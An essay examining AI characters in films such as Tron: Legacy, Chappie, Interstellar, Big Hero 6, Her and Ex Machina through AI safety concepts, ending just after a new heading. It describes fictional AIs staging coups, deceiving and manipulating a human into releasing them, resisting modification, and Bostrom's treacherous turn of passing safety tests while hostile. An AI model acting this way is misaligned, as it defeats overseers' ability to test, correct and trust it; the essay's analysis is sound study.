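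Vision is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently clever machine will turn against people. In their last conversation, Ultron argues that people are doomed and deserve it, while Vision finds them noble despite their flaws. They have much the same information about humanity and draw on the same gem. Their disagreement is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

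Godwin credited J.A.R.V.I.S. with the difference between Ultron and Vision. J.A.R.V.I.S. had been Stark's companion for years and had learned his ethics gradually, much as a child does, so Godwin suggested that "raise your children well" might work better than Asimov's laws. This is an argument for value learning, but one good outcome in a superhero film is weak evidence for it. Vision himself tells the Avengers that he is not what they intended. The outcome also does not excuse Stark, who had no better grounds for confidence when he created Vision than when he created Ultron.

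Vision admits that he may be a monster, and adds, "I don't think I'd know if I were one." His word is therefore poor evidence that he can be trusted, and the Avengers have no time to watch how he behaves. They are persuaded when he picks up Thor's hammer, which only a worthy person can lift. Finch had no such test for his 43 versions of the Machine. Real developers don't have one either, and have to judge a machine's aims from its behavior and from what they can understand of its workings.

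### Clu's question

*Tron: Legacy* (2010) has a purer case of a misspecified goal. Kevin Flynn (Jeff Bridges), a video game designer, has built a digital world called the Grid, which he can enter in person. Since he also has a company to run and a son to bring up, he creates Clu, a program in his own image, and tells him to build the perfect system. Then the ISOs, beings that nobody programmed, appear on the Grid. Flynn thinks they could transform medicine and philosophy, and decides that the order and perfection he had been after meant nothing.

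In *Tron: Legacy*, Flynn doesn't explain to Clu what he means by a perfect system, or not in a way that Clu can use. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft, Flynn is leaving the Grid when Clu stops him and asks, "Am I still to create the perfect system?" Flynn says, "Yeah." Clu then stages a coup, tells Flynn that he has become corrupt, and exterminates the ISOs as an imperfection. Flynn can't reach the exit before it closes, and he spends the next twenty years in hiding. Meanwhile, Clu plans to go through the exit himself and correct the imperfections of the human world.

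Unlike Ultron, Clu has a definite goal from his maker, Flynn, and sticks to it even as Flynn changes. The screenwriters, Edward Kitsis and Adam Horowitz, meant Clu to embody Flynn's younger self, who thought he knew everything. Clu therefore holds Flynn to an order that Flynn gave before he knew better. Yudkowsky and colleagues' AI with the values of 1800 would have the same conflict with people today, and would think they had gone wrong.

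Clu does what safety researchers might recommend and checks with his user before acting, but the check fails because his question is too general. Flynn thinks he is answering a routine enquiry about a project, and Clu takes the answer as permission for a massacre. "Shall I kill the ISOs?" would have got a different answer, but to ask it Clu would have needed to know which part of his plan Flynn would object to, which is most of what the original instruction left out.

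Flynn's absences make matters worse. He says that hours on the Grid are only minutes outside. If the ratio is sixty to one, each eight-hour day at the office leaves Clu unsupervised for twenty days, and a mistake can grow serious before Flynn sees it.

Clu isn't a pure case of a misspecified goal, because he also enjoys the roar of a crowd and stages gladiatorial games that don't serve his goal of perfection. The film's producers consulted scientists from the California Institute of Technology and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but the recorded discussions were about the ISOs and digitising living matter, not the wording of goals. Flynn never finds a way to take his instruction back. He stops Clu at the exit by merging with him, which destroys them both.

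## Fixed rules and learned values in Automata and Chappie

Kevin Flynn never told Clu what he must not do to create a perfect system. He could have built in a rule against killing, or spent years teaching Clu to care about the other inhabitants of the Grid. Gabe Ibáñez's *Automata* (2014) explores the first approach through robots with two rules that nobody is supposed to be able to break. Neill Blomkamp's *Chappie* (2015), which opened within six months of *Automata*, explores the second through a robot who has no rules and learns right and wrong from the people who bring him up.

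A fixed rule is a constraint that a maker builds into a machine so that it holds whatever the machine later learns, wants or hears. Bostrom calls writing such rules "direct specification", and *Automata* adds the claim that the robots cannot remove them. In value learning, the values come from teachers and experience, so they can improve or get worse over time.

### The Pilgrims' two protocols

*Automata* is set in 2044, about twenty years after solar flares killed more than 99 per cent of humanity. The survivors live in a few safe cities and leave manual labour to robots called Pilgrims. A Pilgrim cannot harm any form of life, and it cannot repair or alter itself or another robot. Jacq Vaucan (Antonio Banderas) is an insurance investigator for ROC, the company that makes the Pilgrims. He looks into a policeman's claim to have shot one that was modifying itself.

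Jacq suspects a "clocksmith", a person who alters robots illegally. Dr Dupré, a clocksmith, believes that tampering with the rules would destroy a robot's processor. But when she puts the processor of a burnt Pilgrim into another robot, Cleo, Cleo starts repairing herself. The culprit is a robot that has evolved past the ban and altered several others.

ROC's first machine, which had no limits on its intelligence, wrote the protocols for all later robots on its makers' instructions before they switched it off. ROC then kept those robots much less intelligent, which an executive gives as the reason nobody has ever broken the protocols. The protocols therefore depend on capability control, since they hold only while every robot is less intelligent than the machine that wrote them. People who could not have written the protocols are also poorly placed to check them.

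Cleo and three other robots take the injured Jacq into the desert. He wants to go home to his pregnant wife, but they ignore his orders. The no-harm rule still works, so they have to keep him alive, but he is in effect their prisoner. Asimov's second law would also have made them obey him, but the Pilgrims' protocols don't require obedience.

The robots plan to move to a radioactive region where people cannot follow, and they don't want to rule or punish anyone. They use a nuclear battery from Jacq to finish a new robot, something between a dog and an insect. When ROC's killers arrive, the new robot saves Jacq by pushing their leader off a cliff, which the no-harm rule would have forbidden. Jacq points his gun at the robot, then decides to trust it.

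### Why the ban on alteration matters more

The ban on harm addresses what people fear, but it depends on the ban on alteration, because a robot that can change its own design can remove the ban on harm. A Pilgrim that lost only the ban on harm would be dangerous, but it could not spread the fault or make itself more intelligent. If it lost only the ban on alteration, it could remove the ban on harm from itself and from every robot it met. It could also begin the repeated self-improvement that Good described.

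Whether a robot would want to remove the rule depends on how the rule works. In Yudkowsky and colleagues' example, Gandhi refuses the pill because he cares about the people he might kill. A robot that cared about living things would refuse to delete its no-harm rule for the same reason. If the rule merely blocks the robot from doing something it wants, it has a reason to delete the rule. The Pilgrims seem closer to the second case. The robot that freed the others tells Jacq that no form of life can inhabit the planet for ever, and regards the end of humanity as normal.

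A ban on self-modification also has several gaps. People can still alter the robot, as Dupré does, and a clever robot could pay or trick somebody into doing it, much as the Machine in *Person of Interest* hired typists to restore its memory. Read literally, the Pilgrims' ban on altering robots permits building a new one from scratch. Learning is harder to deal with, because a robot that remembers a route has changed in some way. If the ban covers memory, the robot can't learn its job, but if it doesn't, the robot's behaviour may change a lot while its code stays the same. The ban also preserves any mistakes in the original design.

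### Chappie's three teachers

Deon Wilson (Dev Patel) designs police robots for a weapons company in Johannesburg. In his spare time he writes a program that can think and feel, and when his boss forbids him to test it, he steals a damaged robot. Gangsters kidnap him and make him install the program in the robot. The robot, whose battery will last five days, wakes up as frightened and ignorant as a small child. One of the gangsters, Yolandi, names him Chappie.

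Deon encourages Chappie to paint and, according to The Daily Free Press, gets him to promise to keep out of violence and crime. He also tells Chappie, in a line RetroZap quotes, that many people will say what he can't do "and you must never listen". If Chappie took this literally, he would have to ignore Deon's ban on crime. Yolandi reads to Chappie and teaches him that what he is inside makes him special. Her partner Ninja, who needs 20 million rand to pay a debt, wants a robot that can rob an armoured van. He abandons Chappie in a rival gang's territory to toughen him up, and people there set the robot on fire. Later Ninja shows Chappie a dead dog and a live one and asks, in effect, which he would like to be.

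At first, Chappie keeps his promise when he sees that it applies. "I can't shoot people", he says in dialogue recorded by Movie Mistakes. Ninja gets around the promise by lying. He says bad people stole some cars from "Daddy", meaning Ninja, so Chappie helps to take them back. He also says a blade only puts people to sleep. Fraley (2015), in *‘Chappie’ is confused tale of cute robot in cruel world*, mentions the stabbing, and Silver Chips' *Blomkamp's newest film has a lot of big ideas* describes the same lie told about throwing stars.

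Chappie decides what to do based on his values, such as not hurting people, and his beliefs about what his actions will do. Ninja gives him false beliefs without changing his values. Chappie thinks he is recovering his father's property and putting strangers to sleep, so he can break his promise while sincerely trying to keep it.

A machine that learns its values therefore needs true information as well as good teachers. Chappie could have caught the lie about blades by reading about knife wounds on the internet, where within days he is reading enough neuroscience to copy a mind onto a computer. The lie about the cars is harder to catch, because he can't look up who owns a particular car in a textbook.

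He also needs some way to unlearn bad lessons. Deon can only visit and argue. The company does have a stronger tool, a "guard key" that lets its holder rewrite a robot's software, but Deon's rival Vincent Moore (Hugh Jackman) cuts it out of Chappie and uses it to disable every police robot in the city. In a trailer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Chappie' trailer introduces viewers to a new friendly robot*, Vincent complains that AI is "way too unpredictable". His sabotage is a different problem, because a tool for correcting a robot also works for anyone who steals it. (The removable care chip in *Big Hero 6* has a similar weakness.)

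Learning the truth does not automatically undo what Ninja has taught Chappie. When Chappie learns that Ninja lied about using the loot to buy him a new body, he prepares to kill Ninja. After Vincent's remote-controlled machine kills Yolandi, Chappie breaks his promise out of anger, without being tricked this time, and beats Vincent nearly to death before stopping.

### A knife and a lie

The critic Brooks (2015), in *Chappie (2015)*, complained that Deon had not even given his robot Asimov's laws, when they would have spared him any worry about Ninja turning it into a criminal. The laws would not have helped much against Ninja's lies. A robot can apply a rule against harming people only according to what it believes is harmful. If Ninja hands a robot a knife and says that stabbing a guard will only put him to sleep, and the robot believes him, it will stab the guard and think it has obeyed.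 A rule against actual harm, whatever the robot believes, would be better, but no robot can follow it, because a robot can act only on its own beliefs.

The maker could instead forbid a particular action, such as putting a blade into a person. Ninja's lie about sleep would then make no difference, but he could choose another weapon, and the robot could never perform surgery.

| Situation | Rule against anything the robot believes is harmful | Rule against putting a blade into a person | Values learned from teachers |
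|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja says that stabbing a guard sends him to sleep | Stabs him | Refuses | Stabs him |
| Ninja says that poison gas sends a guard to sleep | Releases the gas | Releases the gas | Releases the gas |
| Ninja teaches for months that guards deserve to be stabbed | Refuses | Refuses | May stab one |
| A doctor asks for help with an operation | Helps, if it expects the patient to benefit | Refuses to cut | Helps, if its teachers have explained surgery |

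Brooks has a point about the third row, since a fixed rule, unlike learned values, protects against a teacher who corrupts the robot's values. Learned values work better when the makers worded a rule too narrowly or too broadly, because a good teacher can explain why gas is as bad as a knife and why surgeons are different. A robot with learned values and a few narrow bans would do better than one with either alone, but it would still release the gas if it believed Ninja and had no way to check what he said.

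### What Blomkamp thought he was making

Blomkamp drew a similar distinction at a 2015 press conference, which Collider transcribed. He said that weak AI follows "a list of protocols", however complex, while strong AI is like a person and can paint a picture or have a thought that nobody has had before. He had come to doubt that people could build strong AI of the kind seen in films, and suspected that consciousness was more than electrical currents in a brain.

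Blomkamp was optimistic about how such a machine would behave if it existed. He said there was evidence that altruism helps animals to survive, so a robot might feel more empathy than people do and need not start a nuclear war. But natural selection favoured altruism in animals that lived with relatives and depended on one another. A robot has no such ancestry, so its makers would have to build the empathy in. Blomkamp also thought that Chappie, left alone for twenty years, would be in a place "sort of unfathomable for humans", which is roughly what Russell and others feared.

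Two years later, in Den of Geek's *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp*, Blomkamp said that critics had misread the film. "It's not about AI. Ex Machina's about AI." He said his subject was sentience, along with nature and nurture, and that he had wanted to make a farce because a solemn film would have been pretentious. He had designed an early version of the robot in about 2003 and finished the main filming in February 2014, two months before the op-ed about *Transcendence*, so the film was not inspired by the warnings that journalists later attached to it. The publicists offered reporters an interview with a Caltech roboticist, but the roboticist had not advised on the film, according to Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*.

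According to the same article, Blomkamp begins to argue that robots become whatever people make them, but weakens the argument by making nearly all the people rotten and the robot good. The Conversation credited Chappie with "some sense of innate respect for human life", since he mostly protects people even though no rules require him to. If that respect is innate, Deon's program deserves some of the credit that would otherwise go to Chappie's teachers. Blomkamp called Chappie a "blank slate robot", but a machine with nothing built in would have no reason to care what its mother thought of it. Chappie arrives ready to trust people and grow fond of them, so his good behaviour is weak evidence that teaching alone would work.

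### Written rules for trained robots

Ten years later, researchers at Google DeepMind were combining the two approaches in real robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) opens with Asimov's laws and describes ways to write and amend a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), drew such rules from 824 works of science fiction and science writing, including *Automata* and *Chappie*. As in *Automata*, the rules were written by a machine, in this case a language model. It recalled moments when a fictional AI made a decision, suggested better and worse choices, and turned them into more than 13,000 rules.

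The researchers then put a selection of these rules into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. The model's training determines how it understands such a rule and whether it complies, so the rule is not fixed as the Pilgrims' rules are. For 51 of the dilemmas, people had voted on what they would want a machine to do. The model agreed with them on 79.4 per cent of the answers without the rules and 95.8 per cent with them. When the prompt contained hostile instructions, which put the model in roughly Chappie's position with Ninja, the rules raised agreement from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent.

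Some of the rules were flawed. One drawn from *R.U.R.* forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which might allow a robot to fight an engineer who came to switch it off. Sermanet and colleagues blamed the prevalence of conflict in fiction. They had the model look for ethical problems and amend its rules, but warned against relying on the results where safety must be guaranteed.

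Developers also train models for safety. In Constitutional AI, a method that Sermanet and colleagues built on, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers use the results to train it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes further training of a robot model on questions about physical safety, some based on hospital injury reports. A model trained this way is unlikely to accept a claim that stabbing sends people to sleep, though it might still accept a false claim about who owns a car.

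*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds a layer that does not depend on the model's judgement of right and wrong. The model considers safety before it acts, and simpler systems take over when necessary. Collision avoidance, for example, can stop a robot's arm from hitting someone even if the model judges the blow harmless.

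## Helpful and adjustable machines in Interstellar, Big Hero 6 and Her

The Pilgrims in *Automata* have rules that nobody is supposed to change, while anyone who talks to Chappie long enough can change what he believes. Most machines fall between the two because they have settings. TARS, a robot in Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014), has settings for humour and honesty. Baymax, the inflatable nurse in Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014), runs on chips that a teenager can remove. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), has almost no settings.

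The machines in all three films are kind to people, but kindness is easy to confuse with obedience. A benevolent machine wants things to go well for the people around it, an obedient one does what they tell it, and an adjustable one lets somebody change how it behaves or what it wants after it has started work. One trait doesn't guarantee the others, since a good doctor is benevolent but won't prescribe whatever a patient asks for, and a car is obedient and adjustable but not benevolent.

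### Robots that don't mutiny

In *Interstellar*, crops are failing on Earth, and a former pilot, Cooper (Matthew McConaughey), takes a small crew through a wormhole near Saturn to look for another planet. Two robots, TARS and CASE, go with them. They are faceless, walking slabs of grey metal. Jonathan Nolan, the director's brother and co-writer, explained in *Q&A* (2014), an Associated Press article, that their makers had designed them as Marines, with a sense of humour and "variable levels of honesty", to put people at ease on long journeys.

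Jonathan Nolan knew that audiences would expect a mutiny. He told Semafor that since *2001* people had been waiting for the ship's computer to "go bad and blow the crew out of the hatch". In 2005 he had written a script with an AI as the villain, which no studio filmed, and for *Interstellar* he wanted the opposite. He described the idea to Drummond, in Wired's *Fallout Producer Jonathan Nolan on AI* (2026). The robots would have the virtues that people most admire, and viewers would feel slightly uncomfortable before realising that a robot need not turn on its crew. When he had looked for friendly AI in fiction, he said, he had found almost nothing except Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people and machines share a civilisation. (He must have discounted Data in *Star Trek*.)

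Jonathan called the robots brave and self-sacrificing, which makes them benevolent, while Christopher stressed their obedience, telling the Associated Press that they "follow orders perfectly" and that a robot can't have a survival instinct. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot suggests that it can. TARS lets Cooper drop it into a black hole to collect data that may save humanity, but a viewer can't tell from this whether it is being brave or following orders.

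Another scene supports Jonathan. Dr Mann (Matt Damon), an astronaut the crew has rescued, steals a lander and tries to take over the ship. He can't dock automatically because TARS has disabled the autopilot without being told to. Cooper asks TARS what its trust setting is, and it replies, "Lower than yours, apparently."

Humans commit all the treachery in Interstellar. Mann faked his data to get himself rescued and rigged his own robot, KIPP, to explode. The professor who planned the mission has lied for years about whether anyone on Earth can be saved. TV Tropes, a site where fans catalogue storytelling devices, points out that the robot CASE could have cut the end of a message that threatened the mission, but plays the crew all of it.

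### What 90 per cent honesty means

TARS's honesty setting is 90 per cent, which alarms Cooper. According to Montages Magazine's *Christopher Nolan's Interstellar, plan B*, TARS explains that complete honesty isn't ideal with "emotional beings", and Cooper decides to be 90 per cent honest with his colleague Amelia Brand too. When he rebuilds TARS at the end of the film, he raises the setting to 95 per cent.

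Cooper can't tell from the percentage alone how far to trust a particular statement. Suppose that TARS inspects the hull 1,000 times, that the hull is damaged 100 of those times, and that TARS lies at random one time in ten. When the hull is damaged, TARS reports the damage 90 times and says the hull is fine 10 times. When the hull is sound, it says so 810 times and raises 90 false alarms. The crew therefore hears "the hull is fine" 820 times, and 10 of those reports are wrong. Such a report is useful because it lets the crew lower their estimate of the chance of damage from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

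TARS would have the same honesty percentage if it lied whenever there was damage and told the truth otherwise. It would then say "the hull is fine" on all 1,000 occasions, so the crew could not learn from it whether the hull was damaged.

| When TARS lies | Times it says the hull is fine | Damaged hulls among these | Chance of damage after hearing "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, one time in ten | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
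| Every time there is damage, and never otherwise | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 times, always about a sound hull | 800 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the setting to 95 per cent helps less than Cooper might hope. If a robot lied at random, 5 of its 860 reports of "fine" would now be false, or 0.6 per cent. If it lied only about damaged hulls, 50 of 950 would be false, or 5.3 per cent. That is over four times the random liar's rate at the 90 per cent setting. Cooper would do better to leave the setting alone and tell TARS which subjects it must never lie about.

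TARS's own explanation makes this more urgent. Tact about someone's singing or haircut does no harm, but a robot that lies to spare people's feelings also has a reason to lie about a hole in the hull, because few things would upset an emotional being in space more.

The humour setting is less serious. According to Movie Mistakes, Cooper sets it to 75 per cent, TARS starts a countdown to self-destruction, and Cooper hastily lowers the number. The joke works because viewers know films in which a robot makes such a threat in earnest. Fandom reports that TARS also offers to switch on a "cue light" whenever it is joking. People can still enjoy a joke when the light is on, but a similar light for lies would stop them from deceiving anyone.

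### Baymax with and without his care chip

In *Big Hero 6*, robotics student Tadashi Hamada builds Baymax to look after the sick. According to a copy of a fan encyclopedia hosted on BreezeWiki, Baymax's care chip contains more than 10,000 medical procedures and most of his personality, and it also stops him from harming people. His chest has slots for three more chips.

Tadashi dies after running into a burning building to save his professor, Robert Callaghan. His fourteen-year-old brother, Hiro, comes to believe that a masked man set the fire. Hiro loads karate moves onto a second chip and builds Baymax a suit of armour. With both chips in place, Baymax can fight but won't injure anyone. The masked man turns out to be Callaghan, who faked his own death and says Tadashi died through his own mistake. Hiro pulls out the care chip and orders Baymax to kill Callaghan. Baymax attacks him and fends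 off Hiro's friends until one of them, Honey Lemon, pushes the chip back in. Baymax then apologises for the distress he has caused.

Without his care chip, Baymax is a strong machine that knows how to hit people and does what Hiro says, though he doesn't hate Callaghan. He was obedient all along, but the chip had limited which orders he would carry out.

When Hiro tries to remove the chip a second time, Baymax keeps the port in his chest shut. TV Tropes' *Tear Jerker / Big Hero 6* transcribes the argument, in which Baymax asks whether "terminating" Callaghan will improve Hiro's emotional state. Hiro says yes, then no, then that he doesn't know. Baymax asks whether this is what Tadashi wanted, and Hiro gives up after Baymax plays recordings of Tadashi working through test after test to build a robot that would help people.

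### Who should be able to take the chip out?

Baymax is plainly right to refuse when Hiro, a grieving boy, wants to use him for murder, but that doesn't mean a good machine should resist every change it dislikes. Baymax holds Hiro to the wishes of Tadashi, the robot's late maker. Clu does much the same with Kevin Flynn's old order in *Tron: Legacy*, and the result is a massacre. Baymax's refusal turns out well because Tadashi wanted him to heal people and programmed the chip competently. If Tadashi had entered a lethal dose for a common drug, Baymax might, for the same reason, refuse to open his access port to the engineer who came to correct it.

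Baymax's refusal is easier to defend because of how he resists. He shows Hiro the evidence instead of fighting him, running away or pretending to agree. Hiro can also stop him, because Baymax shuts down when his patient says, "I am satisfied with my care." A machine that refuses to become a weapon but lets people switch it off is much less worrying than one that also resists being switched off. The phrase is a poor off switch, though. According to BreezeWiki, Baymax won't leave until his patient says it, which is a problem if the patient is unconscious.

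It would be better if Baymax never had to decide whether to open his access port. Anyone in Cooper's crew can safely change how many jokes TARS tells, but removing a ban on killing should take more than one person. If opening the port had required a second team member's agreement, the attack on Callaghan wouldn't have happened, since Hiro's friends all objected. In practice, anyone who can reach Baymax's chest controls his values. Hiro later makes another chip that gives Baymax a sense of justice even if the care chip is removed, but in the television series that followed, a villain's chip can still override the others.

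### The balloon arm in Pittsburgh

Hiro has already disabled another safeguard, Baymax's soft body, before he touches the care chip. Don Hall, one of the film's two directors, took the idea for the soft body from an inflatable arm he saw at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011. Siddharth Sanan had built the arm for his doctorate in the laboratory of the roboticist Chris Atkeson, where researchers wanted to make robots that could wash and feed elderly and disabled people. *Carnegie Mellon's Inflatable Robotic Arm Inspires Design of Disney's Latest Character* (Spice, 2014) reports that Sanan studied pool toys to learn how to make the parts, and that Sanan showed the arm could rub his body with a washcloth and steer a spoon into his mouth.

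Atkeson gave his reasons for making robots soft in Robohub's *The real soft robots that inspired Baymax, with Chris Atkeson* (2015). Computers crash, robots then move unexpectedly, and children grab them by the legs. A metal robot weighing 100 to 150 kilograms can then hurt somebody. Momentum and energy are proportional to mass, so at the same speed a 15-kilogram robot hits with a tenth of the energy of a 150-kilogram one. A soft, light body is a form of capability control. It protects the patient from a blow even if the software is faulty or malicious, but it doesn't protect them from the wrong injection.

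The armour Hiro uses to turn Baymax from a nurse into a fighter removes that protection, but Atkeson liked the idea. He thought a house robot could put on a suit when it needed to be strong, much as people pick up tools, and that this would be a cheap way to get more work out of it. The drawback, as the film shows, is that a robot in a suit is only as safe as its software. DARPA (2014), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that it had helped pay for the research behind Baymax.

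Atkeson had the same complaint as Jonathan Nolan. Hall recalled in WNYC's *The Challenge Of 'Big Hero 6'* (2014) that Atkeson was tired of films about technology running amok and kept asking when a robot would get to be the hero. Hall and Atkeson's recorded conversations were about bodies and nursing, so the story of the chips probably came from Disney's writers. The film also influenced Atkeson, who later started a project called Build Baymax, with one group working on the body and another on the brain.

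### Samantha leaves

*Her* came out in December 2013, four months before *Transcendence*. Jonze said he got the idea in the early 2000s from an article about a website where people could exchange messages with an AI. The hero, Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix), is a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living. When he installs a new operating system, it asks whether he would like a male or a female voice. He says female, and he chooses almost no other settings.

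The system names itself Samantha (voiced by Scarlett Johansson), tidies Theodore's email, cheers him up and falls in love with him. She is benevolent from the start but not especially obedient. Theodore gets a book published only because she sends a selection of his letters to a publisher without asking him. She also doesn't tell him until he asks that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them.

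Then all the operating systems leave together. Samantha says goodbye tenderly, and Theodore is heartbroken but unharmed. Nobody can call her back, and the company that sold her does nothing. Nobody could have stopped her if she had wanted to do something worse.

Jonze also makes it easy for Samantha to leave peacefully. Shortly before they go, the operating systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter, whereas a real AI would still need a data centre. Unlike the chess robot, the operating systems then have no reason to take anyone's computers or energy, so Samantha can be kind without giving up anything she needs.

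### From "her" to the warmth setting

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that spoke in a warm, flirtatious voice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her". A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI Samantha in Her, said that she had turned down his offer to voice the product, and that one of its voices, Sky, sounded so much like her that her closest friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said that it had cast another actress, who used her natural speaking voice, before it approached Johansson. The dispute was about the rights to a voice. Altman's post invoked Samantha's charm but not the end of the film, when she leaves her users.

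OpenAI's next problems were closer to those TARS raises. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT dishonest for the sake of tact, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. That August it offered preset personalities, including a cynic and a listener, and in December it let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down. These controls resemble TARS's humour setting, though designers might have thought of them without seeing *Interstellar*. None of them sets honesty directly, but the flattery in April suggests that making an assistant warmer can also make it less honest.

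Some users lost a companion in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model from the 2024 demonstration. People who had grown attached to it protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Unlike Samantha, who chose to leave Theodore, GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT by the company's decision, in February 2026. Also that month, Jonathan Nolan told Drummond that AI might give disadvantaged children a tutor that never forgets a question they have asked, but that he was "very concerned" about who controls the technology.

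## Concealed plans in Ex Machina, Upgrade and I Am Mother

The machines in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* and Grant Sputore's *I Am Mother* each have a concealed plan, a long-range aim that an AI hides behind cooperative behaviour until it can act on it. They seem as helpful as TARS in *Interstellar* and Samantha in *Her*, but TARS tells Cooper its honesty setting, and Samantha admits to Theodore, when he asks, that she loves other people too.

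A concealed plan doesn't require lies, because a machine can keep quiet about its aim and tell the truth about everything else. Many lies also serve no plan. TARS, for example, might tell an astronaut that his singing is fine and want nothing in return. Chappie stabs people out of error rather than a concealed plan, because he believes that a blade only puts them to sleep, and he would stop if somebody corrected him. Samantha changes her mind, since she is fond of Theodore when she tidies his email and outgrows him later. She would probably have stayed if she had been able to leave in her first week, whereas a machine with a concealed plan would have left at once.

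### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill the wrong people. Engineers make the machines smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Then a laboratory builds a far more general AI, tests it in a sealed environment, sees only good behaviour and lets it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn": the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong enough to win. *Treacherous Turn*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains that a weak AI has reason to wait because it gains more from trade than from force and its operators can still shut it down.

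Passing a safety test is evidence that a machine is friendly only if hostile machines are less likely to pass. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new machines are hostile, and that friendly machines always pass. If every hostile machine failed, the 90 machines that passed would all be friendly. If half of the hostile machines failed, 95 machines would pass, and 5 of those, or about 5.3 per cent, would be hostile. If all the hostile machines recognised the test and behaved well, all 100 would pass, and the chance that a machine that passed was hostile would still be 10 per cent, however many times the test was repeated.

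Under this argument, bad behaviour counts against a machine, but good behaviour leaves the estimated chance that it is hostile at 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks a well-behaved machine is probably hostile therefore needs some other reason. The argument also assumes the machine can recognise a test, plan beyond it and never slip. Clumsier machines would presumably act too early, and their makers might learn from that. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), thought Bostrom's chapter on the subject was the most important in the book, but expected critics to find weak points in its reasoning.

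A treacherous turn can begin without a concealed plan. Bostrom's happiness machine might sincerely please its sponsor with good advice for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It would have a concealed plan only if it then kept the idea to itself. In another of his examples, the AI doesn't need to survive, because its successor will have the same goal. It breaks down in some reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it draw the wrong lesson and trust the successor.

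### Nathan's maze

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), who owns the world's most popular search engine, brings a programmer, Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson), to his remote house for a week. Caleb thinks he has won a staff competition. Nathan has built a robot, Ava (Alicia Vikander), and tells Caleb he will be "the human component in a Turing Test", in which a judge talks to a hidden machine and decides whether it is a person. Caleb points out that Ava isn't hidden. Nathan replies that she would easily pass that test, and that he wants to know whether Caleb still feels she is conscious when he can see she is a robot.

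This too is a cover story. According to the dialogue in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan finally explains that he was testing Ava, "a rat in a maze" whose one way out was Caleb. He had used Caleb's search history to pick a decent man with no family or girlfriend. To escape, Ava would have to understand what Caleb wanted and use it, and Nathan takes her success as proof of true AI.

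Ava tries to win Caleb's trust over several interviews. In the second, she asks whether he is single and what family he has. A power cut then stops the cameras, and she warns him not to trust Nathan. She causes the cuts by reversing the current in the plates that charge her batteries. In the third, she puts on a dress and proposes a date. In the fifth, she asks what will happen to her if she fails, and whether he wants to be with her. Nathan tells Caleb that he will wipe her memory to build the next model, so Caleb decides to reprogram the locks to open during a power cut. Nathan learns of the plan from a battery-powered camera, but Caleb reprogrammed the locks the night before. Ava gets out, and she and another robot, Kyoko, stab Nathan to death. Ava asks Caleb to stay where he is, then leaves him behind a locked door.

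Very little of what Ava has told Caleb is clearly false. Nathan does lie to him, she is in danger, and she does want to see a busy traffic intersection, since she goes to one as soon as she is free. If she deceives Caleb, it is about her feelings, and the only witness to those is Nathan. He says after the third interview that she isn't pretending to like Caleb, but on the last day he says that she might be.

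Nathan's test in *Ex Machina* is dangerous because a machine can pass it only by manipulating somebody into releasing it. The machine most likely to pass is therefore the one he should least want to release, and he relies on some doors and a camera to stop Ava. He foresees that Caleb will try to free her and thinks he has prevented it by refusing to get drunk on the last day, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors.

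### Whose idea was it to leave?

Several scenes in Ex Machina suggest that Ava wants to escape for its own sake, although Nathan talks as if escape were an exercise he had set. If it were only an exercise, she would be doing what he built her to do, and it would seem unfair to call her treacherous. But Nathan never tells her to escape in any scene, and when Caleb says he has come to test her, she says she didn't know. In Nathan's recordings, one of her predecessors asks him three times why he won't let her out. Ava also keeps trying to escape after she has passed Nathan's test. When he orders her back to her room, she asks whether he will ever let her out, he says yes, and she attacks him.

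Ava would have had a reason to leave even if Nathan had not given her a wish for freedom. Losing her memory would stop her from pursuing almost anything else she wanted, just as being unplugged would stop Omohundro's chess robot from playing chess. She raises the possibility before Caleb tells her what Nathan intends. Nathan gave her the opportunity to escape and may have supplied part of the motive, but by the end she is acting for herself.

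Garland sided with Ava. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, he described her as "a sentient creature who is imprisoned and wants to get out". He told Andrew Bloomenthal of Creative Screenwriting that he had written her as a person, not a machine. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, he said that sentient machines would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them. This made him uneasy about the open letter of January 2015, which asked that AI systems do what we want.

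If Ava is conscious, she was probably entitled to escape, though leaving Caleb to die is much harder to defend. A prisoner with a just grievance has as much reason to hide her plans as a villain does, so Caleb could not have told from Ava's behaviour which one he was freeing.

### Four glasses of sake

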